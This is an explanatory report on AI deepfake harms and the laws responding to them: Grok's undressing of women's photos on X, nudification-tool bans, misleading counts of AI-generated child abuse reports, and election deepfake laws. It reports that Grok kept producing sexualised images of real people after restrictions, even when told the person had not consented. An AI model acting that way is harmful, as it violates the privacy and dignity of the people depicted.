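Grok is a chatbot and image generator made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into X, which Musk also owns. In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit pictures posted by other people by telling Grok what to change. Many users told it to undress women or put them in transparent bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly in reply.

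The New York Times counted about 312,000 images from Grok in the nine days before the trend took hold on New Year's Eve, and 4.4 million in the nine days after. This was a jump to a new level rather than sustained exponential growth, which would have meant doubling in less than two and a half days and producing nearly 30 billion images every nine days a month later. Software that undresses people in photos had existed since 2019, mostly on obscure websites that charged for it. X offered it free to hundreds of millions of people, and no earlier count of deepfakes could have shown when a company would decide to do that.

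Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the best-known estimate, which comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January, and used an AI tool to find the sexualised ones. Scaling up from the sample, it estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

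The main estimate, three million out of 4.6 million, is 65%, and its sampling error is well under one percentage point because the sample is large. The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could have moved it anywhere between roughly 18,000 and 28,000.

CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing as a sexualised image. It did not look at users' prompts, so it could not separate an altered photo of a real woman from a picture of an invented one, or from a picture somebody had made of herself. Its estimate of 3 million therefore covers sexualised images in general, not only non-consensual ones. The New York Times used a narrower definition and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Even if only one in ten of those showed a real person who had not agreed,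 there would have been 180,000 in nine days, about twice the number of deepfake videos found on the whole internet in 2023.

xAI, which owns X, could reduce the harm about as quickly as it had created it. On 9 January it limited image editing to paying users, which critics said merely put a price on the abuse. On 14 January X stopped Grok from undressing real people in images on the platform, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to do so. When Reuters journalists tested Grok after the restrictions, it produced sexualised pictures for 45 of their first 55 requests, even when they said the person in the photo had not consented. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X.

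Governments reacted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines followed. All three restored access within about three weeks after the company promised safeguards, so the blocks were among the most reversible measures taken. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January under Britain's Online Safety Act, California's attorney general opened one two days later, and the European Commission began its own on 26 January. In February French police searched X's offices in Paris. By July, as The Next Web (2026) reported, xAI faced investigations on three continents and a class action over sexual images of children. The US Senate also passed a bill in January that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the makers.

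Britain's response shows that regulation can lag even after a law has passed. In June 2025, Parliament made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult, or to ask somebody else to create one. Ministers had not yet brought the offence into force when Grok's images spread. They then hurried to do so, and it took effect in February 2026, as Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on* noted.

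### Bans on nudification tools

A nudification tool turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexualised image. Most laws so far punish the person who makes or shares the image, but some governments now want to ban the tools.

DeepNude, the first well-known tool, shows why this is difficult. The program, which removed clothes from pictures of women, went on sale on 23 June 2019 and had 95,464 active users that month. Four days after the launch, a critical article drew so many visitors that the program's website crashed, and its makers withdrew it, explaining that "the world is not ready for DeepNude". People who had downloaded the program repackaged and shared it, and two new websites soon offered what they called improved versions, one for as little as a dollar a picture. Ajder and colleagues concluded that the creators had lost control of the software as soon as anyone could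 download it.

A ban can do little about copies like these, but it may keep such tools out of app stores, search results and advertising, where most casual users would find them.

Three such bans had got furthest by December 2026:

| Place | What the ban covers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Making or supplying nudification tools | Announced on 18 December 2025, days before the Grok episode; included in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 |
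| European Union | AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or CSAM | Agreed in May 2026 as a change to the AI Act, with a compliance date of 2 December 2026 |
| Minnesota | Letting users nudify pictures of identifiable people | In force on 1 August 2026; on hold since 2 October |

The British plan predates the Grok images, but the scandal removed most of the opposition to it. The scandal also led directly to the European ban, whose compliance date is too recent for any enforcement to have taken place.

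Minnesota was the first American state to ban the technology itself. Its legislature passed the law 197 to 1, and it was enacted on 7 May 2026. The law forbids operators of websites, apps and software to let users create a realistic image that shows an identifiable person's intimate body part when the original photo did not. The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this, according to Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*.

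xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts speech the US Constitution protects. A federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He held that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, and that a company with a genuine fear of such harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", in a passage quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*. In August the US Justice Department took xAI's side, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

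The law did change Grok for a while. xAI had altered it in Minnesota before the September ruling, according to Ticong's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (2026). On 2 October, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction that puts the law on hold while the case continues. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudified pictures, and that the company has begun suing users who get around them.

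Some people who dislike both Grok and Musk think xAI has a good case. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, compares the ban with Minnesota's older law on genuine images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 under strict scrutiny. That law survived because it was narrow. It applied only to people who intentionally shared a picture without consent, when they knew or should have known that the person pictured expected privacy, and it had seven exemptions, including for journalism, medicine and art. The nudification ban applies regardless of consent or intent. Read literally, it could penalise a company whose software let a woman make a nude picture of herself.

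Minnesota defends the law largely by pointing to the "staggering amount" of child abuse material that it says Grok and similar products generate. Masnick answers that such material was already illegal and that the ban is not limited to pictures of children. He thinks a law aimed only at AI-generated child abuse images might have survived. He seems right about this, but such a law would not protect adult women, who are the most common targets and whom the legislature meant to protect.

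Kosseff, a law professor, focuses on a related weakness, the law's strict liability. A company can owe the penalty even if it did not know what a user was doing and had tried to prevent it. He expects the Eighth Circuit's review to help settle what an AI company must have known or intended before a state can penalise it for its users' images.

A narrower law that banned only images made without consent would be easier to defend in court but harder to apply, because image tools have no way of knowing whether the woman in a photo agreed. Legislators could instead require reasonable safeguards and penalise companies that don't have them. Such a law would have applied to X in the first week of January 2026, when Grok was publicly editing photos to undress strangers at users' request. A company whose filter usually works would not face a $500,000 penalty just because one determined user got past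 it.

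## AI-generated child abuse images and the count that misled

Most counts of adult sexual deepfakes come from companies that sell detection software. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the United States has an official count. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that Congress set up, has run a reporting service called the CyberTipline since 1998. American online companies that become aware of suspected CSAM on their services must by law report it there, and NCMEC makes the reports available to police in the US and abroad. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

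In January 2023 NCMEC began counting reports with a link to generative AI, meaning software that produces images, video or text on request. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page on its website, gave these totals:

| Year | AI-linked reports | Doubling time since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | – |
| 2024 | 67,000 | 3.1 months |
| 2025 | 1.5 million | 2.7 months |

Almost three-quarters of the AI-linked reports that the CyberTipline received in 2025 came from one company's checks on its own data, and that company says none of them involved an AI-generated image. With those reports included, another year of growth at the 2025 rate would have produced more than 30 million AI-linked reports in 2026, more than the CyberTipline received on all subjects in 2025.

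### One checkbox with several meanings

In October 2023 NCMEC added a checkbox labelled "Generative AI" to the standard form on which companies file their reports. NCMEC's technical instructions say that the box means the file itself is believed to be AI-generated. But Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, wrote in a January 2026 open letter, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, that companies also ticked it when a user had typed a request for an abuse image, when a user had uploaded an existing abuse picture to an AI tool, and when the company had found an old abuse picture in the data it was collecting to train a model.

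A company can explain which of these it means in a free-text field, but it doesn't have to. If it leaves the field empty, a report about a newly made image looks the same as a report about a photograph taken twenty years ago.

Pfefferkorn and her colleagues interviewed NCMEC about this in February 2025 and published their findings that May, two months before the figures made headlines. The checkbox probably distorted the earlier growth figure too. It did not exist for most of 2023, so part of the fourteenfold rise from 2023 to 2024 may reflect companies starting to use it.

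### Six months of wrong headlines

In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of the year. The story, reprinted in Malaysia's The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), opened by describing a new flood of material created by AI. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports and OpenAI, in second place, 75,000. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that the Times added a correction a day later, saying the total included attempts to create such material. The corrected description was still wrong about most of the reports.

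The number reached Congress within two weeks. On 22 July Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill that would encourage AI developers to screen their training data for CSAM. The press release from Cornyn's office, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), said that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate" and cited nearly half a million incidents in six months. The bill would have led more companies to do what Amazon was already doing, which would probably have raised the count further.

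In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) put AI-linked reports for the first half of 2025 at 440,419, up from 6,835 a year earlier. This is about 45,000 below the figure in the Times, perhaps because NCMEC had reclassified some reports in the meantime. The article attributed a rise in child sex trafficking reports, from 5,976 to 62,891, to a new law requiring companies to report trafficking, but it gave no cause for the rise in AI-linked reports.

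Bloomberg found the explanation in late January 2026. Its story, reprinted as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), reported that Amazon had been scanning data, mostly from the public web, before training its AI models on it. Software compared the files' hashes with those of known abuse images, the method StopNCII uses, and reported every match. An Amazon spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material, and that Amazon had set the matching threshold to catch too much rather than too little, which produced "a high percentage of false positives".

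Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the AI-linked reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM. At first, she and Techdirt both took Amazon's matches to be pictures of real victims. But Amazon (2026) told the Senate in April that its staff had since checked all 1,098,047 reports from these scans and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM, or one in 251. It retracted the rest.

A scan for something very rare easily produces results like this, because false alarms can greatly outnumber real finds. Amazon says it scanned billions of files. If software wrongly flags one harmless file in 2,000, a scan of two billion files will produce a million false alarms.

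Pfefferkorn blamed Amazon for not explaining its reports, which according to NCMEC contained neither the file nor its hash, and NCMEC for publishing the totals without saying what they contained. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, yet NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only a week before she wrote.

Readers of the original story could have suspected a reporting artefact, because it showed that Amazon alone had filed nearly four-fifths of the reports. Amazon's AI division had gone from filing 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000.

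### What the other reports contained

In March 2026 NCMEC sent Congress a breakdown of the 1.5 million, and the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee published it in April in *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

| Type of report | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | over 12,000 |
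| Users making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it by uploading a file and typing instructions | over 30,000 |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no typed instructions | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | over 3,000 |
| An AI link, but too little information to say what it was | over 133,000 |

These numbers add up to about 1.43 million, some 70,000 short of the total. A revised version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* closes most of the gap by raising the last category to more than 200,000. It also leaves out Amazon's reports and gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000". NCMEC's annual report for 2025 still gives the total as 1.5 million.

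Only about 7,000 reports, or one in 200 of the original total, clearly concern users who had made or possessed AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC also uses a broader figure of 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it, which is the sum of the three categories that involve users and CSAM files. About four-fifths of these cases involve no typed instructions. The police should know about any abuse picture that someone puts into an AI tool, but the report may not show what the person wanted the tool to do.

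The growth rate depends heavily on which of these figures a regulator compares with the 4,700 reports of 2023.

| What the 2025 figure includes | Reports | Doubling time since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything with an AI link | 1.5 million | 2.9 months |
| Everything except Amazon's scans | over 400,000 | 3.7 months |
| Users possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM | over 182,000 | 4.5 months |
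| Users making or possessing it | over 7,000 | 3.5 years |

The two narrower comparisons overstate the doubling time, because the 4,700 reports from 2023 probably also included several kinds of case. Correcting for this would require a breakdown of those reports.

The second figure is the one now in circulation. Childlight, a child-safety research institute, compared 4,700 with 400,000 in its 2026 index and calculated a rise of more than 8,400%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). The arithmetic is right and the count excludes Amazon's false positives, but nobody knows what part AI played in half of the 400,000 reports. Childlight warns that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated CSAM, but headlines are likely to repeat the percentage without that warning.

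Georgia is a smaller example. *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI* (2026), from the senator's office, lists 14 reports of AI-generated material from the state in 2023, 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first three months of 2026. The office called this a 3,100% increase, which understates the change in pace because it compares a quarter with a full year. However, NCMEC can assign a report to a state only if the company includes a location. More than 90% of the reports from xAI, the maker of Grok, originally had too little information for police to act on, and the company has since begun supplying locations. Some of Georgia's increase may therefore be cases that nobody could previously trace to the state.

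Some commentators overcorrected when they learned of the error. Pfefferkorn wrote that there never was a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that reports of it were "very low-volume". She relied partly on Fallon McNulty, an NCMEC official who had told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon submitted very few AI-related reports. That does not fit the breakdown published in April, in which AI-linked reports rose about sixfold in 2025 even without Amazon's scans. However, xAI alone filed over 135,000 reports that year, so a single company may again explain a good part of the rise.

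Companies also fail to mark much of the AI-generated material they report. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies had marked just over 11,000. The same checkbox therefore produced a count that was far too high for one company and too low for many others. A yearly count of the files staff labelled would track growth better, because trained people would apply one definition throughout.

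### Evidence that the harm is real

NCMEC has identified more than 275 children as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM. Its web page dates these cases to 2024 and 2025, while its annual report dates them to 2023 onwards. Both would be right if it identified few or none in 2023. In many cases the offender was somebody in the child's life. Others were strangers who made a fake picture of a child and used it for blackmail. The true number of victims must be higher, because somebody has to recognise the child before NCMEC can count a case.

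The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them taken down, has the best evidence about the images themselves. Its analysts look at each one and decide whether it is AI-generated and whether it breaks British law, so a company's checkbox doesn't affect the count. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 15,036 such images and videos for 2024 and 2025, 8,029 of them in 2025. The 2024 total must have been 7,007, and subtracting the videos from that gives the number of still images.

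| What IWF analysts counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | up 26,385% |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | down 34% |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | up 15% |

IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the last increase as 14%, a difference due to rounding. The rise in videos has received much more attention. The headline of IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) applied the 260-fold rise in videos to all AI-generated material, which had grown by about 14%.

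The number of still images probably fell because offenders switched to video. Several free video models came out in 2025, and IWF analysts say they saw people move from making pictures to making films. The IWF also warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. One report can lead to hundreds of pictures, and the average number of items per report fell from 36 to 16, so a few large collections could have accounted for much of the 2024 total.

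A 260-fold rise in a year means the number of videos doubled about every six weeks, and at that pace there would be more than 900,000 in 2026. But growth had already slowed well before the end of 2025. The IWF had found 1,286 videos by early July, according to the Times story, which leaves about 2,160 for the rest of the year. Comparing those two halves gives a doubling time closer to eight months. The videos are still a serious problem, since 65% of them fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the IWF saw that year.

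Still images then rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. That comparison uses a 2025 total of 4,512, which is 74 lower than the one in the IWF's annual report, but the higher total still gives an increase of 38%. The choice of starting year changes the estimated growth rate much more. The monthly rate was doubling about every six months when measured from the 2025 average, but 2025 was a low year, and the doubling time is about two years when measured from the 2024 average.

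In 2025, AI-generated material still made up only 1% of the criminal images the IWF dealt with and about 5% of the criminal videos, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. These shares cover only what analysts found, and they could hardly find pictures that an offender makes at home and never shares.

Children's own reports are a useful check because they do not depend on where analysts search or which company scans its files. Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the British helpline Childline, lets under-18s request the removal of sexual images of themselves. Since 2025 they have been able to flag an image as a suspected fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 397 reports of suspected fakes in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, so the monthly rate roughly doubled. Analysts confirmed that 221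 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports involved images that met the legal definition of CSAM.

That confirmation covers only whether an image is illegal. The IWF relies on the child's belief that it is fake, and a fake can be made with ordinary editing software as well as AI. Some of the increase may also come from more children knowing about the service, since reports of sexual blackmail passed their 2025 total within six months too. Even so, each report comes from a child who says there is a fake sexual picture of them, so counting reports is much closer to counting victims than counting files is.

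### Why governments did not wait for a count

Realistic AI-generated child abuse images were already illegal in Britain when IWF analysts found the first examples in spring 2023. Statutes from 1978 and 1988 treat a fake that looks like a photograph in the same way as a photograph, and a 2009 law covers cartoons and other drawings. Prosecutors did not need a new offence, so the response lag for this part of the problem was zero.

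A government can justify banning AI-generated child abuse images without knowing how common they are. A single case can do severe damage, especially when the image shows a real child, and models that offenders have adapted with existing abuse images exploit the victims in those images again. A ban stops very little lawful activity, so it would do almost no harm if it proved unnecessary. Even a small chance that the problem will grow is therefore enough to justify one.

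A strict law still has the drawback that it will also catch teenagers, as South Korea's did. NCMEC says classmates often make the fake nudes that circulate in schools.

The justification is weakest for pictures that show no real child. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "virtual" child pornography in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), partly because making it involved no crime against a child. It rejected the government's arguments that such pictures encourage abusers and make it harder to prosecute people over real ones. Police and charities make similar arguments about AI. Helen Rance of Britain's National Crime Agency said in the IWF's March release that the material "fuels and escalates offending", but she gave no figures.

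The argument about prosecution is stronger now than it was in 2002. The best fakes look like photographs even to trained analysts, who often recognise them only because they know the victim's face from older pictures. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a "deepfake defence", in which people accused over genuine abuse footage say AI made it. Police may also lose time searching for a child who doesn't exist.

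American prosecutors can use obscenity law against wholly synthetic images, but the penalties and procedures differ from those for other CSAM. The ENFORCE Act would impose the same penalties whichever law prosecutors use, and Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act* explains that this includes registration as a sex offender and no time limit on prosecution. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2025 (Sen. Cornyn's office, *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously*, 2025). That was six weeks before Bloomberg's story, and the argument for equal penalties would be the same with 7,000 reports as with 485,000.

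The IWF's report on 2025 found that some EU member states had not made AI-generated CSAM illegal. A proposed directive would require every member state to ban making and distributing it, and in October 2026 the IWF (2026) was still urging the EU to act.

Britain has also targeted the tools used to make these images. In February 2025 the government proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI "image-generator" for child abuse, with up to five years in prison. By October 2026, according to Pandey, adapting or distributing such models was illegal. The offence is much narrower than Minnesota's nudification ban because it is aimed at tools made for this purpose, which have no lawful use, and not at companies whose general image models are misused. Like other rules on downloaded models, it is hard to enforce.

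The IWF wants the government to require companies to test their models before release. Britain plans to let approved bodies, including the IWF, run such tests, but no law requires companies to run them. A testing requirement would apply to every developer of image models, though most of their users do nothing wrong. To judge whether the requirement is justified, a government needs to know how much of the material comes from commercial services and how much from models that offenders run themselves.

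### Police time, the choice of measure and trust

If the ban was justified anyway, the wrong count might seem harmless. But police, regulators and the public used it for other purposes.

None of Amazon's 1.1 million reports gave police a suspect or a location. The reports contained so little that nobody can have spent long on any one of them, so the better evidence of wasted time concerns other companies. NCMEC told the Senate that TikTok routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation, which caused serious workflow problems for police and NCMEC's own staff. The Washington Times (2026) described investigators flooded with "innocuous" pictures that distracted them from valid cases. The law punishes companies that knowingly fail to report, so over-reporting is safer for them. It harms investigators and any child whose case is delayed by false reports.

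Scrutiny improved the reports fairly quickly. The Senate Judiciary Committee opened an inquiry into Amazon, xAI and six other companies in April 2026. By August, Amazon was having people check matches before reporting them and including each file's web address, according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). If AI-linked reports fall in 2026, the most likely reason is that Amazon has stopped sending a million false positives.

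A wrong count can also lead a government to the wrong measure. Amazon's 380,000 reports were evidence about training data, and the company says it knows of no case in which its models produced CSAM. But someone who believed the reports were of AI-generated images would want limits on Amazon's image tools. NCMEC's breakdown suggests another priority, because the largest group of reports with a known cause, after Amazon's, involves people putting existing abuse files into AI tools. Services that scan uploads can catch these people and report them to the police.

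The companies that look hardest for abuse images report the most. A company that never scans its data has nothing to report, and a model running on an offender's own computer sends no reports. A regulator who used the CyberTipline total to decide which companies needed stricter rules could punish the careful ones.

The effect on trust is harder to measure. Campaigners and officials repeated a mostly false number for half a year, and people who remember that may doubt the next warning, even one based on images that analysts have checked or on children who came forward themselves. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun redesigning its reporting system, which will take several years, but that its reports would only be as good as the information companies chose to give. Childlight recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures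 of the two. In June 2026 Ossoff (2026), a US senator investigating AI's effects on children, asked NCMEC to define what it means for a report to have a "generative AI nexus", more than two years after NCMEC began publishing counts of such reports.

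## Election deepfakes and the laws passed before they were common

AI-generated child abuse images were already illegal in many places, and police were already investigating cases, when the official count went wrong. By contrast, several American states outlawed election deepfakes (fabricated recordings, pictures or videos of candidates and other public figures) when there were hardly any.

### The warnings about 2024

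More than 60 countries, home to about half the world's people, held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts. It warned that AI was amplifying false information that could "destabilize societies". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he worried about AI's ability to manipulate voters, with an election due the following year.

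Neither warning included a number that anyone could check later, such as how many deepfakes would circulate or how many voters would believe them.

Some researchers disagreed at the time. *Generative AI and elections*, an article from Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, argued that people had overestimated AI's influence on election results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had also predicted that there would be no flood of AI misinformation. They thought the hard part of deceiving voters was getting a lie in front of them, which AI does not make easier. Earlier warnings had also come to little. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019 partly for fear of misinformation, similar worries preceded the 2020 American election, and news outlets predicted a flood of it when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023.

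### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a voice like President Biden's asked them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans street magician to make the recording. The magician said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Kramer said he had wanted to show how dangerous AI could be.

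The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone services, acted 18 days after the calls. It ruled on 8 February that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need a person's consent to use one in an automated call. The commission had already done some of the work in an inquiry into AI and phone calls that it opened the previous November. In September it fined Kramer $6 million under another old law, which forbids callers to fake the number that recipients see.

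The FCC could respond this quickly because Congress had written the 1991 law about unwanted automated calls in general, so the agency only had to decide that AI voices fell under it. The Federal Election Commission also relied on existing law that September. It declined to write a new rule on AI and said that its ban on fraudulently impersonating other candidates applied regardless of the technology used.

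New Hampshire brought criminal charges against Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it.

Nobody knows whether the call kept anyone from voting. Biden was not on the ballot but won easily with write-in votes. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording, and that the recording could fool only people who believed the president was calling to tell them not to vote.

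### What researchers counted afterwards

For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED's database of known uses of AI in the 2024 elections worldwide. They classed a case as deceptive if someone had meant to make viewers believe something false, such as that a candidate had said words he never said. They did not count satire, translated speeches or chatbots' wrong answers as deceptive. By this definition, 39 of the 78 cases were deceptive. Four of those were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics.

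The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published several reviews during the year. In December, Meta reported how much of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms was AI-generated.

| Who counted | What they looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | WIRED's database of AI use in 2024 elections | 78 cases, 35 of them political deception |
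| Alan Turing Institute, May 2024 | 112 national elections held or due since January 2023 | Signs of AI interference in 19 |
| Alan Turing Institute, September 2024 | Britain's general election in July | 16 AI fakes that went viral |
| Meta, December 2024 | Fact-checked misinformation around major elections | Under 1% was AI content on elections, politics or social issues |

After the American election, the Turing Institute reported no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result, but added that there was too little data to be sure.

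The first three results are report counts, so they may miss voice messages that circulate only in private WhatsApp groups. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the WIRED list may have gaps, though a similar list kept by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had only 133 entries over a longer period. The May review also included elections that had not yet taken place.

Comparisons with other kinds of fake are more informative, because the same fact-checkers looked for both. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found that "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often in the American campaign as AI-generated content. Cheap fakes are made by ordinary means, such as slowing down a video or cutting a word from it. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. In one Indian example, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed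 to predict his opponent's victory.

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor. This explains why AI made little difference to people who wanted one fake, but it would save a great deal of money for someone who wanted a different fake for each of 500 local races.

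Some of the damage came from real recordings. During the British campaign season, a video of the Labour MP Rachael Maskell telling a crowd that the country must "keep going" with mass migration looked like a deepfake because her lips and words did not seem to match. The video was genuine but dated from a 2015 rally for refugees, according to Verdict, a technology news site. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it a real danger of AI that politicians caught on true recordings can call them fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

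### The state laws and the courts

Texas passed the first American law against election deepfakes in 2019, when nearly all known deepfake videos were pornographic. About 20 states had such laws by the November 2024 election, and more than 30 by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. Most require a label on political ads that contain deepfakes. A smaller number ban deceptive deepfakes for a set period before an election.

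| Law | What it does | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | Makes it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to hurt a candidate or sway the result | In force in 2026 |
| Minnesota, 2023 | Makes it a crime to spread such deepfakes in the 90 days before an election | A judge refused to block it in January 2025; X sued that April |
| Oregon, 2024 | Requires campaign material to disclose AI fakes | First test case in 2026 |
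| California AB 2839, 2024 | Bans deceptive election content from 120 days before a vote | Blocked after 15 days, struck down in August 2025 |
| California AB 2655, 2024 | Requires large platforms to remove or label such content | Struck down in August 2025 |

A parody prompted California's two laws. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a fake campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Elon Musk shared it without saying it was a joke, and Governor Gavin Newsom replied that such a video should be illegal. Newsom signed the bills on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day.

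Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law went well beyond defamation and fraud, which states can already punish, and covered false or misleading statements about politics, the kind of speech American courts protect most strongly. It allowed parody only with a label in letters as large as the largest on the screen, which would have filled the whole picture in Kohls's video. Mendez thought it was better for others to answer misleading speech. He struck the law down for good in August 2025. That month he also struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with the 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts.

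AB 2839 was in force for only 15 days of the 2024 campaign. AB 2655 was not due to take effect until January 2025.

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend it but did not decide whether it was constitutional. She found that Kohls faced no threat of prosecution because the law did not cover his parodies, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. Another judge later said xAI had also waited too long in the nudification case. Minnesota had defended its law with a statement from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on misinformation, but Provinzino threw it out because it cited academic articles that an AI tool had invented.

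Courts had upheld laws on intimate images largely because they protected privacy. Even a dishonest attack on a candidate is part of a public argument, and the official who decides that it is deceptive may belong to the rival party.

### What the laws cost and what they prevented

Court battles were the most visible cost of these laws. A state that loses a free-speech case usually has to pay the other side's lawyers as well as its own. A law may also deter people from making lawful satire, and nobody has counted how many people have been deterred. The labelling laws are much less of a burden, since a campaign only has to add a line of text, and a legislature could repeal them without much loss.

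No study appears to have shown that any of these laws prevented a deception or changed what voters believed. Some experts interviewed by PolitiFact after the 2024 election partly credited legislation for the small number of deepfakes, along with safeguards at AI companies. Legislation may have helped, because campaigns employ lawyers and would rather avoid a test case. But fakes made with ordinary editing were legal in most places and required no AI company's permission. If rules on AI had been the main thing holding deceivers back, many would have switched to ordinary editing, which would partly explain why those fakes outnumbered AI ones seven to one. The ratio alone doesn't show how many switched.

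Enforcement has been limited. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that the state's law got its test case two years after it passed, when the secretary of state's office began investigating videos by Jonathan Lockwood, a candidate for Congress. He had already lost the Republican primary. The Texas law has a different weakness, which is that its ban applies only during a 30-day window. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that much of the damage would already have happened by then.

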